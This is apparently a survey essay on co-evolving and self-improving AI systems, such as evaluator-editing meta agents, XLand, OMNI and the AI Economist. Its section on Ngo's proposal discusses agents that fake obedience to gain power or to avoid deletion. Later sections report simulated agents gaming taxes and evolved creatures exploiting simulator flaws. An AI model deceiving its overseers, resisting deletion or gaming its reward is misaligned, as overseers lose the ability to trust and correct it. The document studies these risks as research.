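| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Freezing the meta agent removed most of the gain, which suggests that its edits to itself mattered. However, the starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. Hyperagents did not differ significantly from the hand-customised system in either task. It may therefore save designers the work of customising a system, but it may not produce better results.

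### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, or RQGM, builds on Hyperagents by letting the evaluators evolve too. Its meta agent can edit the task agents, the evaluators, and its own code and instructions. The language model, the anchor data, and the code that runs the search stay fixed.

1. RQGM freezes one evaluator, which grades the task agents for a period called an epoch.
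2. During the epoch, the meta agent creates new versions of the task agents and rival evaluators.
3. At the end of the epoch, RQGM compares the evaluators on examples with known answers. The one with the highest score grades the agents in the next epoch.
4. If the evaluator has changed, RQGM deletes all the scores that depended on the old one. It regrades old agents only when the search returns to them.

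The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its results. An evaluator that gets 8 out of 10 examples right scores about 0.53, while one that gets 70 out of 100 right scores about 0.62. The second ranks higher because there is more evidence that it is reliable.

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with a similar system whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, RQGM solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the other system solved 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. Both gaps are only a few tasks, and each result comes from a single search. RQGM also used a code reviewer alongside the benchmark's own tests, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from letting the reviewer evolve.

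The gain was larger in paper writing, where no benchmark can score a new paper directly. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from RQGM's writer and 21.8% of those from the other system's writer, at about the same search cost. No human reviewers saw the papers, so these figures don't show whether the science improved.

AI reviewers can also favour writing by AI. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of papers from each group, but it agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the earlier reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and they had no human ratings of the AI papers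 to check this.

### Changing the model's weights

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further by training the language model itself. Their method, MASS, uses a single model to solve tasks, judge the results and revise the way it works. The training method and the tools and memory around the model stay fixed.

The model writes a workflow, which is instructions that divide a task among copies of the model and specify what each copy should report. The copies carry out the task, and the model compares the result with the best one so far and revises the workflow. After several revisions, it runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the results. It then trains on records of the 15 best runs, with the workflow removed from the instructions, so that it learns to organise the work without being given one.

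This loop has no external check because the model uses its own judgements to select the workflows and the training examples. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results, but MASS didn't use their verdicts.

On three research tasks kept out of training, the model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original model after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On MLR-Bench, which asks for complete machine-learning papers, its average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 because it finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31. The average score of the finished papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. Scores on two programming benchmarks also fell, from 37.5% to 35.2% and from 62.6% to 61.1%.

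Much of the benefit may come from the model using an existing skill more often. After one cycle, the model won 62.4% of comparisons with the original across 11 tasks. When Lee and colleagues told both models to organise a team, its win rate fell to 53.5%. The original model could already coordinate copies of itself, but rarely did so without instructions.

### Better at the task or better at improving?

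Most of these results show that an agent got better at its task. To show that it also got better at making improvements, researchers have to test the edits it makes. Zhang and colleagues measure this with improvement@k. They freeze a meta agent, let it create up to k new task agents, and calculate how much the best of these improves on the starting agent's test score. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of up to 50 new agents scores 0.35, improvement@50 is 0.15.

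Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to grading Olympiad mathematics, which the meta agents had not practised. The original meta agent had a median improvement@50 of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards made large gains, while those from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine made almost none. In a further test, nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, not from the task agent that came with it. This is direct evidence that the ability to improve other agents can carry over to a new subject. But the original task agent again failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of what carried over may be the ability to fix such basic faults.

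Lee and colleagues separated the ability to write workflows from the ability to carry them out by having the original model carry out workflows written by both itself and the first trained model. The trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. Each model had used its own judgements and its own workers while developing its workflows, so we can't tell from this which part of the process improved. The model also became a better judge without being trained as one, and its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 93% over two cycles.

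Lee and colleagues argue that the ability to revise workflows limits the speed of improvement more than the ability to judge them. Replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the judge and the reviser. The survey by Chen and colleagues puts the evaluator first. The two views can both be right, because a search with an imperfect judge can find good workflows quickly and still go wrong over many cycles if the judge's errors accumulate.

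RQGM's results don't establish whether it got better at making improvements. Both systems in the comparison could edit their own meta agents, and Iacob and colleagues mainly compared the resulting task agents and evaluators.

None of these studies establishes that improvement accelerates, which would require each generation to make larger gains than the one before with the same resources. In MASS, the first trained model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second beat the first in 60.8%. These results are consistent with acceleration, but they cover only two cycles and three tasks.

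## How far do the world and its incentives set the direction?

Suppose a player earns a point for every moment it spends near a purple sphere. If the sphere starts beside the player, standing still is enough. If it starts out of sight, the player has to search for it, and if it is rolling down a slope, the player has to catch it. The reward is the same in all three worlds, but the player needs a different ability in each.

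A designer can steer co-evolution without changing the judge or the learning procedure by choosing the physics of the world, the resources in it, the range of possible tasks, and how much one agent gains from another's success. For example, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a simulated 3D world with a huge range of games.

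### Many games in one world

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. A program lays out the world's floors, ramps and objects. The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or seeing the opponent, and the player earns a reward of 1 at every time step when its goal is true. About 200 relations can be combined into more than 10^37 possible two-player games.

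The other players matter as much as the layout. Suppose two players each want to hold a purple or a yellow sphere. If one grabs the purple sphere and runs, the other should go for the yellow one. But if the first player attacks on sight, the second may do better to hide or strike first.

Stooke and colleagues measure how far the players' interests coincide:

cooperativeness = (situations that reward every player) / (situations that reward at least one player)

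A two-player game's cooperativeness can be measured as the number of outcomes that reward both players divided by the number that reward at least one. If one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid, three outcomes reward at least one player and one of them rewards both, so the game scores 1/3. Hide-and-seek scores 0, and a game with a single shared goal scores 1. A designer can use this measure to choose a mix of rivalry and teamwork without specifying how anyone should play.

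Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to be useful. Before the agent trained on a task, the agent and a control player that acted at random each played it ten times. The task entered training only if it passed three tests: the agent rarely got a high score, the agent usually beat the control by some margin, and the control did badly. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds for these tests. The training system periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

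The training tasks gradually came to include stronger opponents and more competition, although nobody had set either as a target. Without selection, the score that agents could reach on nine-tenths of the test games fell by about 65%.

After five generations of training, the final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that wasn't impossible. It could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that the designers had kept out of training. On a selection of handwritten tasks, it scored 39% of a generous upper limit without further training and 77% after 30 more minutes of training. An agent trained from scratch reached 9% in the same time.

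The failures show how closely the agent's abilities depended on the worlds it trained in. In one task, the target lay across a chasm, and the agents fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place with no escape. The final agent could turn a loose slab into a ramp, which it had never needed to do in training, but it failed at tasks that required several ramps.

### Worlds with hidden rules

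XLand's successor gave players a reason to experiment. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules that make objects disappear and others appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The game can hide some of these rules, so the player has to discover them. The player gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so using one attempt to find a rule can help it in the next.

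The agent, AdA, is the one whose novelty levelled off after about a month. It improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks, without any change to its network's weights. On 30 handwritten tasks, its scores rose about as quickly across attempts as human players' scores did.

Choosing tasks by estimated regret, with a version of Prioritized Level Replay, worked much better than choosing them at random. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also raised scores on unseen tasks, especially for larger networks. Task complexity also mattered, because when two pools of the same size were compared, using a larger network helped less with the simpler pool.

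AdA also failed at a task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another. XLand's generator hardly ever produces that situation.

### Ready-made and generated worlds

XLand's objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) instead used commercial video games, whose scenery, menus and rules are far more varied. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks.

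These skills came from training in games as well as general knowledge. Without that training, Gemini Pro completed 7.0% of the test tasks and the smaller Gemini Flash-Lite 3.2%, while SIMA 2, which builds on Flash-Lite, came close to human players. In Minecraft, which the team had kept out of the training, SIMA 2 completed 26 out of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for its predecessor. But the training lowered SIMA 2's score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 15% below the original model's.

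The team also placed SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a neural network that generates a playable scene from a description or picture. SIMA 2 could find its way to named places in photorealistic towns and landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. These were demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how often it would succeed.

An agent can train further in an unfamiliar world by having one Gemini model propose tasks and another rate videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game, first with a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds, the agent scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task. Gemini's ratings were both the training signal and the measure of progress, so the result depends on how well they match real success. When Gemini also proposes the tasks, the designer can steer the training by changing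 Gemini's instructions, for instance by telling it which skills the agent still lacks.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* distinguishes symbolic environments, which run on explicit rules or code, from neural ones such as Genie 3's worlds. A program can reliably check results in a symbolic environment, while a neural one can include things nobody programmed. The survey finds that researchers have established ways to test whether an environment works correctly but have done less to measure its diversity, complexity or realism. It also finds that existing environments are poorly suited to training several agents together.

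### Harder worlds for software agents

Even a large collection of environments may contain few useful ones. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gathered 47,678 public environments for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Each consisted of an instruction, the files and software to work with, and tests of the result. The team kept only 127. They required a working reference solution and sound tests, and rejected any environment that Claude Opus 5 solved in more than half of its attempts or in fewer than 30 turns on average. They then generated more environments to make a starting set of 500.

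To make these harder, Fan and colleagues defined difficulty without reference to any particular agent. An expected solution is a series of steps, each applying a skill in some scenario. Its difficulty is

D = Σ [−log p(scenario) − log p(skill given the scenario)]

where p is how common something is in general, which a research agent can estimate by searching the web. With logarithms to base 2, a step has a difficulty of 3 if its scenario has a probability of 1/4 and its skill 1/2. Two such steps have a difficulty of 6. A task therefore becomes harder if it has more steps, less common scenarios or less common skills.

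A group of language-model agents edited each environment in one of these three ways, repeating this for 15 generations. Each new version had to pass a quality review, its reference solution had to succeed, and an agent that did nothing had to fail. During training, a scheduler started with the earliest versions and moved on to later ones once the agent succeeded in at least seven of eight attempts.

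Fan and colleagues compared this method with two others, using the same number of environments and the same model to write them. The table shows each agent's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, over 200 training steps.

| How the environments became harder | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Merging environments the agent failed | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing new ones around the agent's weaknesses | 62.9% | 55.1% |
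| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Fan and colleagues call the method in the middle row co-evolution. They argue that its environments depend too heavily on the current agent's mistakes, which become rare as the agent improves. But their own scheduler also responds to the agent's results, so their method counts as agent–environment co-evolution too under Zong and colleagues' definition. The results suggest that a designer can set the direction in which problems develop separately from the pace at which the learner meets them. However, the scheduler may account for some of their method's lead, and taking the best score from repeated tests on the benchmark inflates the results of all three methods.

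### A planner that sets taxes

The incentives between agents can also adapt while the agents learn. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained a group of simulated workers together with a planner that taxed them. In the main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten workers collect resources, trade them and build houses. More skilled workers earn more for the same effort.

A worker's utility is

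u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's money, L is the total labour, and η controls how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 0.5, for instance, 100 coins are worth 18 units of utility and 400 coins are worth 38, before subtracting labour. A tax that takes coins from a rich worker and gives them to a poor one can therefore raise total utility, but it may also discourage work.

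At the start of each simulated year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and all the workers receive an equal share of the revenue. The planner can see trades but not how skilled anyone is. Every worker faces the same rates, according to *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work.

In one version, the planner's objective is equality multiplied by productivity. If productivity is 100 and equality is 0.5, the score is 50. A tax that lowers productivity to 90 but raises equality to 0.6 would increase the score to 54. The other version adds up the workers' utilities, giving more weight to workers with lower incomes.

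Training the planner and the workers together is unstable, because a new tax changes the best way to work and the workers' response changes the best tax. Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced first a penalty for labour and then taxes. They exposed the workers to highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise, so that the workers learned to respond to many possible schedules.

In a simple test economy where each side makes only one decision, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as Saez's formula, which gives the best tax for that case. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers on one of the maps, it improved the balance of equality and productivity by 12% and the weighted sum of utilities by 8%.

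The workers also learned to reduce their taxes strategically, which nobody had programmed them to do. Because taxes were annual, a worker could pay less by changing when they earned their income. For example, if the rate were 40% on the first 10 coins and 10% on the rest, a worker who earned 10 coins in each of two years would pay 8 in tax, while one who earned all 20 in one year would pay 5. The planner kept its advantage over the Saez formula despite such strategies because it had trained against workers who were looking for them.

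The results apply only to the simulation, which has few workers, all of whom pursue their own utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen definition of welfare and on people responding only through the modelled actions. Real taxpayers might, for example, move abroad. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up that applies the AI Economist approach, describes itself as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using its policies in the real world.

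The workers are playing a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They compete for resources but share the tax revenue. The planner governs the game by changing what the workers earn. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* finds that co-evolution lacks an improving reference. Providing one would be another kind of control from above. A designer could control the standard for judging the workers' progress and leave their payoffs alone.

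### Could the world favour safer motivations?

Agents that look for ways around a tax are pursuing the goal their designers gave them. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) considers how a world might influence the goals themselves. The post is part of *Shaping safer goals*, a series Ngo describes as "speculative brainstorming".

Ngo starts from the premise that rich simulations with many agents are a plausible route to general intelligence, because rivals and partners keep creating new problems. Designers might reward the agents only for gathering virtual food, but the agents could learn to communicate, form coalitions and work out the physics of their world. The reward would then have little to do with the abilities that made the agents useful. Supervising the agents by marking their behaviour as good or bad would also be hard, because gathering virtual food has no clear equivalent in the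 real world.

The other main premise is that motivations formed during this long training would be hard to change later. Suppose an agent learned to gather resources because that nearly always helped, and its designers then trained it briefly to run a company without hoarding. It might give up its old goal, or it might realise that pretending to obey was the best way to gain power and resources in the long run. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely, since it takes only one new inference and leaves the old goal in place.

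Ngo therefore proposes that people give the agents instructions inside the simulation during the long training, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. If obeying always brought more food, an agent that only wanted food would behave the same way as an obedient one.

The structure of the world could also help. Ngo suggests pairing a planner, which is given the task, with a worker, which receives only the planner's short commands. Both get the same reward, so the worker has to pay attention to the planner's goal. Training each worker with many planners, and changing the task partway through, should favour workers that keep following commands over those that pursue a goal of their own.

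One commenter objected that agents might learn to follow instructions only because doing so helped them survive and gain resources. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped starting the instructions early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training, would help. Conflicting instructions would also weaken the agents' earlier motivations.

That reply works only for motivations that obedience doesn't serve. An agent that wants to survive will follow even an unpleasant order if it expects its designers to delete it otherwise. It will earn the same rewards as an agent that values obedience for its own sake, so designers can't use the rewards to tell the two apart. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a version of the idea that adds transparency tools, which let people examine what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves.

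Current agents only partly fit Ngo's first premise. SIMA 2 gets its language and much of its reasoning from Gemini's earlier training, so it may already have some of its tendencies when it enters a game.

XLand provides some evidence about behaviour, but not about motivation. Stooke and colleagues took 13 versions of their final agent from different points in training and matched every pair in 1,000 worlds. In one game, an agent could choose between two equally distant spheres, only one of which the other player wanted. Later versions more often chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, though this did not clearly increase their average reward. The versions had not trained against each other, so the habit must have come from other games.

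Another test was based on Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Agents became more cooperative with copies of themselves as training went on, but were more likely to dominate versions with much less training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to cooperate with a less capable partner. If the same is true of more advanced agents, Ngo's proposal has a problem, because the people giving the instructions could be the less capable partners.

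## Can human judgement guide the process while it runs?

Designers usually fix a world and its incentives before training starts, so they can't foresee every useless thing a learner might practise. A kitchen robot could spend all its time rearranging the cutlery. Each arrangement is new and the robot gets better with practice, so neither a novelty score nor a learnability score would rule the task out. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that some learnable tasks are not worth learning. They add that every formula for measuring interest so far has had loopholes. For instance, a search that maximises novelty may produce endless solutions that differ only superficially.

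People can often see that a task is pointless even if they can't state the rule it breaks. The simplest way to use this ability is to let them choose which candidates survive.

### Breeding pictures by hand

In interactive evolution, a person takes the place of the fitness function. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let visitors breed pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The user picked one or more pictures from a set as parents, and the site showed their mutated offspring. After some rounds, the user could publish a favourite, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. In their paper *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues recommend this approach where fitness is subjective or hard to express formally.

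Users often found things they weren't looking for. Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, started from an alien face that another user had published and tried to breed more aliens. In some of the offspring the eyes had moved down and the picture began to look like a car, so Stanley bred cars instead. Other pictures had longer histories, including one that 30 users worked on in succession.

Aiming for a particular Picbreeder image from the start works less well. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note that evolution with a single objective fails to recreate Picbreeder images even when the finished image is the target. Quality-diversity search does better, and ordinary neural-network training succeeds if someone fixes the network's structure first. Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori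 Objectives on Evolution and Representation* when they ask whether setting an objective has a hidden drawback.

The main limit on human guidance is the user's patience. Lehman and Miikkulainen point out that one person can make only so many choices before getting tired or bored, and that collaborative sites help by spreading the work. The surviving data from Picbreeder, one such site, cover 9,758 published images, which took nearly 200,000 rounds of human selection at about 20 rounds each.

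### Adjusting the selection pressure live

In *Prospects for Computational Steering of Evolutionary Computation* (2002), Bullock, Cartlidge and Thompson proposed a compromise between having a person choose every parent and letting the computer run without intervention. They compared the operator to an air-traffic controller, who guides planes that would keep flying without instructions.

One prototype displayed two co-evolving populations, hosts and parasites. For each, the operator saw a live graph of fitness and a curve showing how selection rewarded success. A slider under the curve changed the population's virulence, which sets how often an individual should win to earn the highest reward. If the parasites were winning almost every contest, the operator could lower their virulence until the hosts recovered.

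Bullock and colleagues did not measure whether this helped. Their software was still at an early stage, and they planned to compare novices with experts and then ask the operators how they had made their decisions, hoping to use the answers to design an automatic method. The automatic method that Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tested dates from 2011, so this control no longer needs a person. Other researchers tried live steering elsewhere, for example in *Computational steering of a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm for engineering design* (Shenfield, Fleming and Alkarouria, 2007).

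An operator can use relative scores to spot disengagement, but not to judge overall progress. The operator also cannot use two sliders to exclude a pointless task, because the sliders only change how strongly selection favours winning.

### A language model in place of the person

OMNI stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". Zhang and colleagues reason that language models are trained on a vast amount of writing in which people reveal what they find interesting or boring, so a model might be able to make the same judgements. Their system uses two filters to choose an agent's next task.

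The first filter measures learning progress. For each task, it keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one slower to respond. The difference between them shows how fast performance is changing. For example, if the faster average is 0.3 and the slower one is 0.2, learning progress is 0.1, before an adjustment that gives more weight to changes at low success rates. The filter ignores the sign of the difference, so it also selects tasks the agent is forgetting.

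The second filter is a language model, GPT-3 or GPT-4. It receives a description of the world, a list of what the agent can already do, and examples of how to judge tasks. It labels other tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of the boring ones by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all had the same learning progress, the agent would practise interesting tasks 14% of the time with the first filter alone, and more than 99% of the time with both.

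Those were the numbers of interesting and boring tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Their second test, BabyAI, had 1,364 kinds of instruction to follow in a small grid of rooms. The third was a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 wrote the tasks and the code to check whether the agent had completed them.

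The table shows the median number of tasks the agents learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned when its success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting only | Crafter, interesting and boring | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them directly, because an agent that learns to make a pickaxe collects plenty of wood along the way.

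The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks of up to ten stages, most of which were too difficult. GPT-4 may have helped by suggesting feasible tasks, whether or not they were interesting.

In Crafter, the researchers decided which tasks were interesting. OMNI did about as well with the language model as it did when using their labels directly, so the model had largely reproduced their choices. The model also handled boring tasks that were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. These results show that a language model can recognise several kinds of redundancy, which is useful but much narrower than a human sense of interest.

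### OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks that a language model writes as programs. The agent was a simulated R2D2 robot that could move, turn and jump.

1. The system keeps an archive of tasks that the robot has learned or failed to learn. It begins with three short descriptions.
2. The system picks an archived task at random and gives a language model the tasks most similar to it. The model describes a new task in ordinary language, which should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
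3. A language model turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward and the end of the task. If the code fails, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the system discards it.
5. The robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy for the closest task it has already learned.
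6. A separate piece of code checks whether the robot succeeded. Training doesn't use this check, so the robot has no incentive to exploit it.
7. The system archives a learned task. It sends a failed one back for changes and, after several failures, archives it as unlearned.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then combined the two. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks. The robot learned 16 tasks in that run and failed six, and the interest check rejected only one.

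Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked the archive or the interest filters. To measure variety, they placed the tasks on a grid according to their text and code, and counted the occupied squares. The full system covered more of the grid, but they ran each method only three times. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other. They also skipped the training in these runs and assumed the robot could learn every task.

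The other comparison did include training, with five runs per method. It used POET's count of novel environments created and solved, but included only tasks that a language model also rated as interesting. The full system again scored highest, but this measure favours it because it had filtered its tasks with the same kind of judgement.

In the paper's study, 50 people agreed with the success check 72.7% of the time. The study did not measure whether they found the tasks interesting.

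Newer work also uses generated training worlds. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) adapts environments to a navigation agent's current policy, and *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on JavaScript games that language models write.

### Do models and people agree?

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate competition mathematics problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

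However, the models seemed to judge interest differently from people. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical participant's judgements of interest, and for at least 90% in the reasoning models' judgements. Using such a model as a judge therefore adds little to a system that already measures difficulty.

People's ratings also varied more than a single model's repeated answers. On its own, only Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, came close to matching the spread of human ratings, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from it. A pool of four models matched the spread about as well as another group of people would.

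OMNI-EPIC needs a model to judge tasks that a model has written, and agreement between models and people was much weaker on model-written problems. Mishra and colleagues took problems written by three models, removed the invalid ones, and showed the rest to 30 people. People found them fairly interesting, rating them about 60 out of 100 on average. But even the best model's ratings accounted for only 11% of the variation in people's ratings, a result that could easily be due to chance. The models had learned to judge problems written by people, and the problems they write themselves tend to be different.

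Yes-or-no questions can also make agreement look better than it is. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o and people generally agreed about which images were interesting, but both said yes to almost all of them, and a filter that accepts nearly everything does little to direct a search.

### A preference for the familiar

In mathematics, a model's taste can be compared with choices that experts have already made. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Some are listed as a file's main results, some appear on lists of important theorems, and some have names. Gangloff measured how often a predictor ranked one of these above another theorem from the same field, where chance would give 50%.

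| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, statement only | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Measurable features | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Both | 81% | 87% | 84% |

The features include the length of the statement and the range of fields the proof draws on. None of them depends on how mathematicians later used the theorem, so a system can use them to choose among new results. Gangloff also found that the three groups of experts valued much the same features, so experts seem to share a sense of what is interesting, which a model could learn.

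When the language model could also see the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the results that people teach and treat as landmarks. That knowledge would help less with a theorem in a field that doesn't exist yet. The models in this test date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

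Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object that even a perfect copy of human taste could be the wrong guide. An artificial learner has different knowledge and learns differently from a person, so it may learn most from different tasks. They propose instead to predict a learner's progress from its past progress, and prove in an abstract model that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

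OMNI partly meets this objection because its first filter measures the agent's own progress, but the filter can measure progress only once the agent has started practising a task. Faldor and colleagues also suggest that a growing archive of discoveries could extend the language model's judgement beyond its human training data, though they leave this for future work.

### When the model does all the selecting

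Earle and colleagues tested this more directly by rebuilding Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the users. In each session, Gemini started from a published picture or a random set, chose parents for 20 generations, and published one result. Other copies of the model rated the published pictures. They ran each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

The table gives three measures: how closely the pictures resemble items from a list of 1,824 everyday things, how widely the pictures vary, and how widely their captions vary. Higher is better for all three.

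| Who chose | Everyday things | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini could breed recognisable pictures almost as well as people, but its collections were hardly more varied than random ones. It kept producing the same few subjects, including dozens of near-identical foxes. It also took smaller steps from one subject to the next. One line of pictures bred by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while Gemini reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

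Giving Gemini a different personality for each session, drawn from a list of 1,000, raised the variety of the pictures' captions above the human level. But 10% to 20% of the pictures were dense grey patterns that people couldn't interpret. The measure counted these as varied content because a model had written the captions. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, compares the patterns to "fooling" images, which a neural network confidently recognises although a person sees nothing there.

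The website also shows a run in which Gemini could see its ten previous steps. The top-rated pictures were all lids of drinks cans, each with a perfect score of 5. Gemini had both chosen which pictures to breed and rated the results.

Zhang and colleagues expected problems of this kind, writing that any model of interestingness will show flaws once a system optimises against it. They proposed updating the model with new human ratings as often as necessary, but haven't tested this. They also expect OMNI to improve as language models do, but in the Picbreeder experiment the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was more prone to getting stuck refining particular images.

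OMNI and OMNI-EPIC put less optimization pressure on the judge, because no part of either system is trained to get its approval. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the Guide stayed reliable even though the proposer trained on its scores, but people had first specified which flaws it should look for.

### What each kind of guidance costs

Choosing one parent from 15 pictures gives the process at most 3.9 bits of information, or 78 bits over 20 rounds. That isn't much for several minutes of someone's attention, but each choice can reflect a preference that nobody has put into words. A slider needs only occasional attention and affects a whole population at once, though it controls only what its designer thought to make adjustable.

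A language model can make the same kinds of choices as a Picbreeder user, and many more of them. In Earle and colleagues' experiment, the six runs of a single setting involved up to 240,000 rounds of selection, more than went into the surviving human archive. But the model's choices need checking, because a model with a fixed bias will repeat it in every run.

The process may not need a judgement at every step. Making a quarter of Gemini's choices at random increased variety without making the pictures less recognisable. When all the choices within a session were random and Gemini only chose starting points and rated results, the score for everyday things fell to 0.082, close to the random level. If the same holds for people, they could skip some rounds but not most.

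A designer could also let a model make the routine choices and ask people to rate a sample of the results, as Zhang and colleagues propose. The sample would have to include tasks the model rejected, or people would never see the ones it wrongly labelled boring.

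## How do co-evolving systems depart from what their designers wanted?

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of jointed blocks and scored each one on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Early creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. They moved fast enough to score well, although anyone watching could see that they weren't walking. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

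The story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They were selected from 90 submissions, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Most of the cases involve evolution towards a fixed score, but co-evolving systems also depend on simulators and scores, in addition to having rivals.

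A system can exploit a flaw in its simulation or score, which designers can patch once somebody finds it. It can also drift in a direction that nobody selected against, and the drift continues until designers measure whatever is drifting. Finally, it can acquire an unwanted trait because the trait helps against rivals, and such a trait tends to come back for as long as the contests reward it.

### Exploiting a flaw

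Sims's physics program calculated movement in small steps, and its errors grew when something moved very fast. Some swimming creatures gained speed from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts, much as the seekers in hide-and-seek exploited their simulator to ride boxes.

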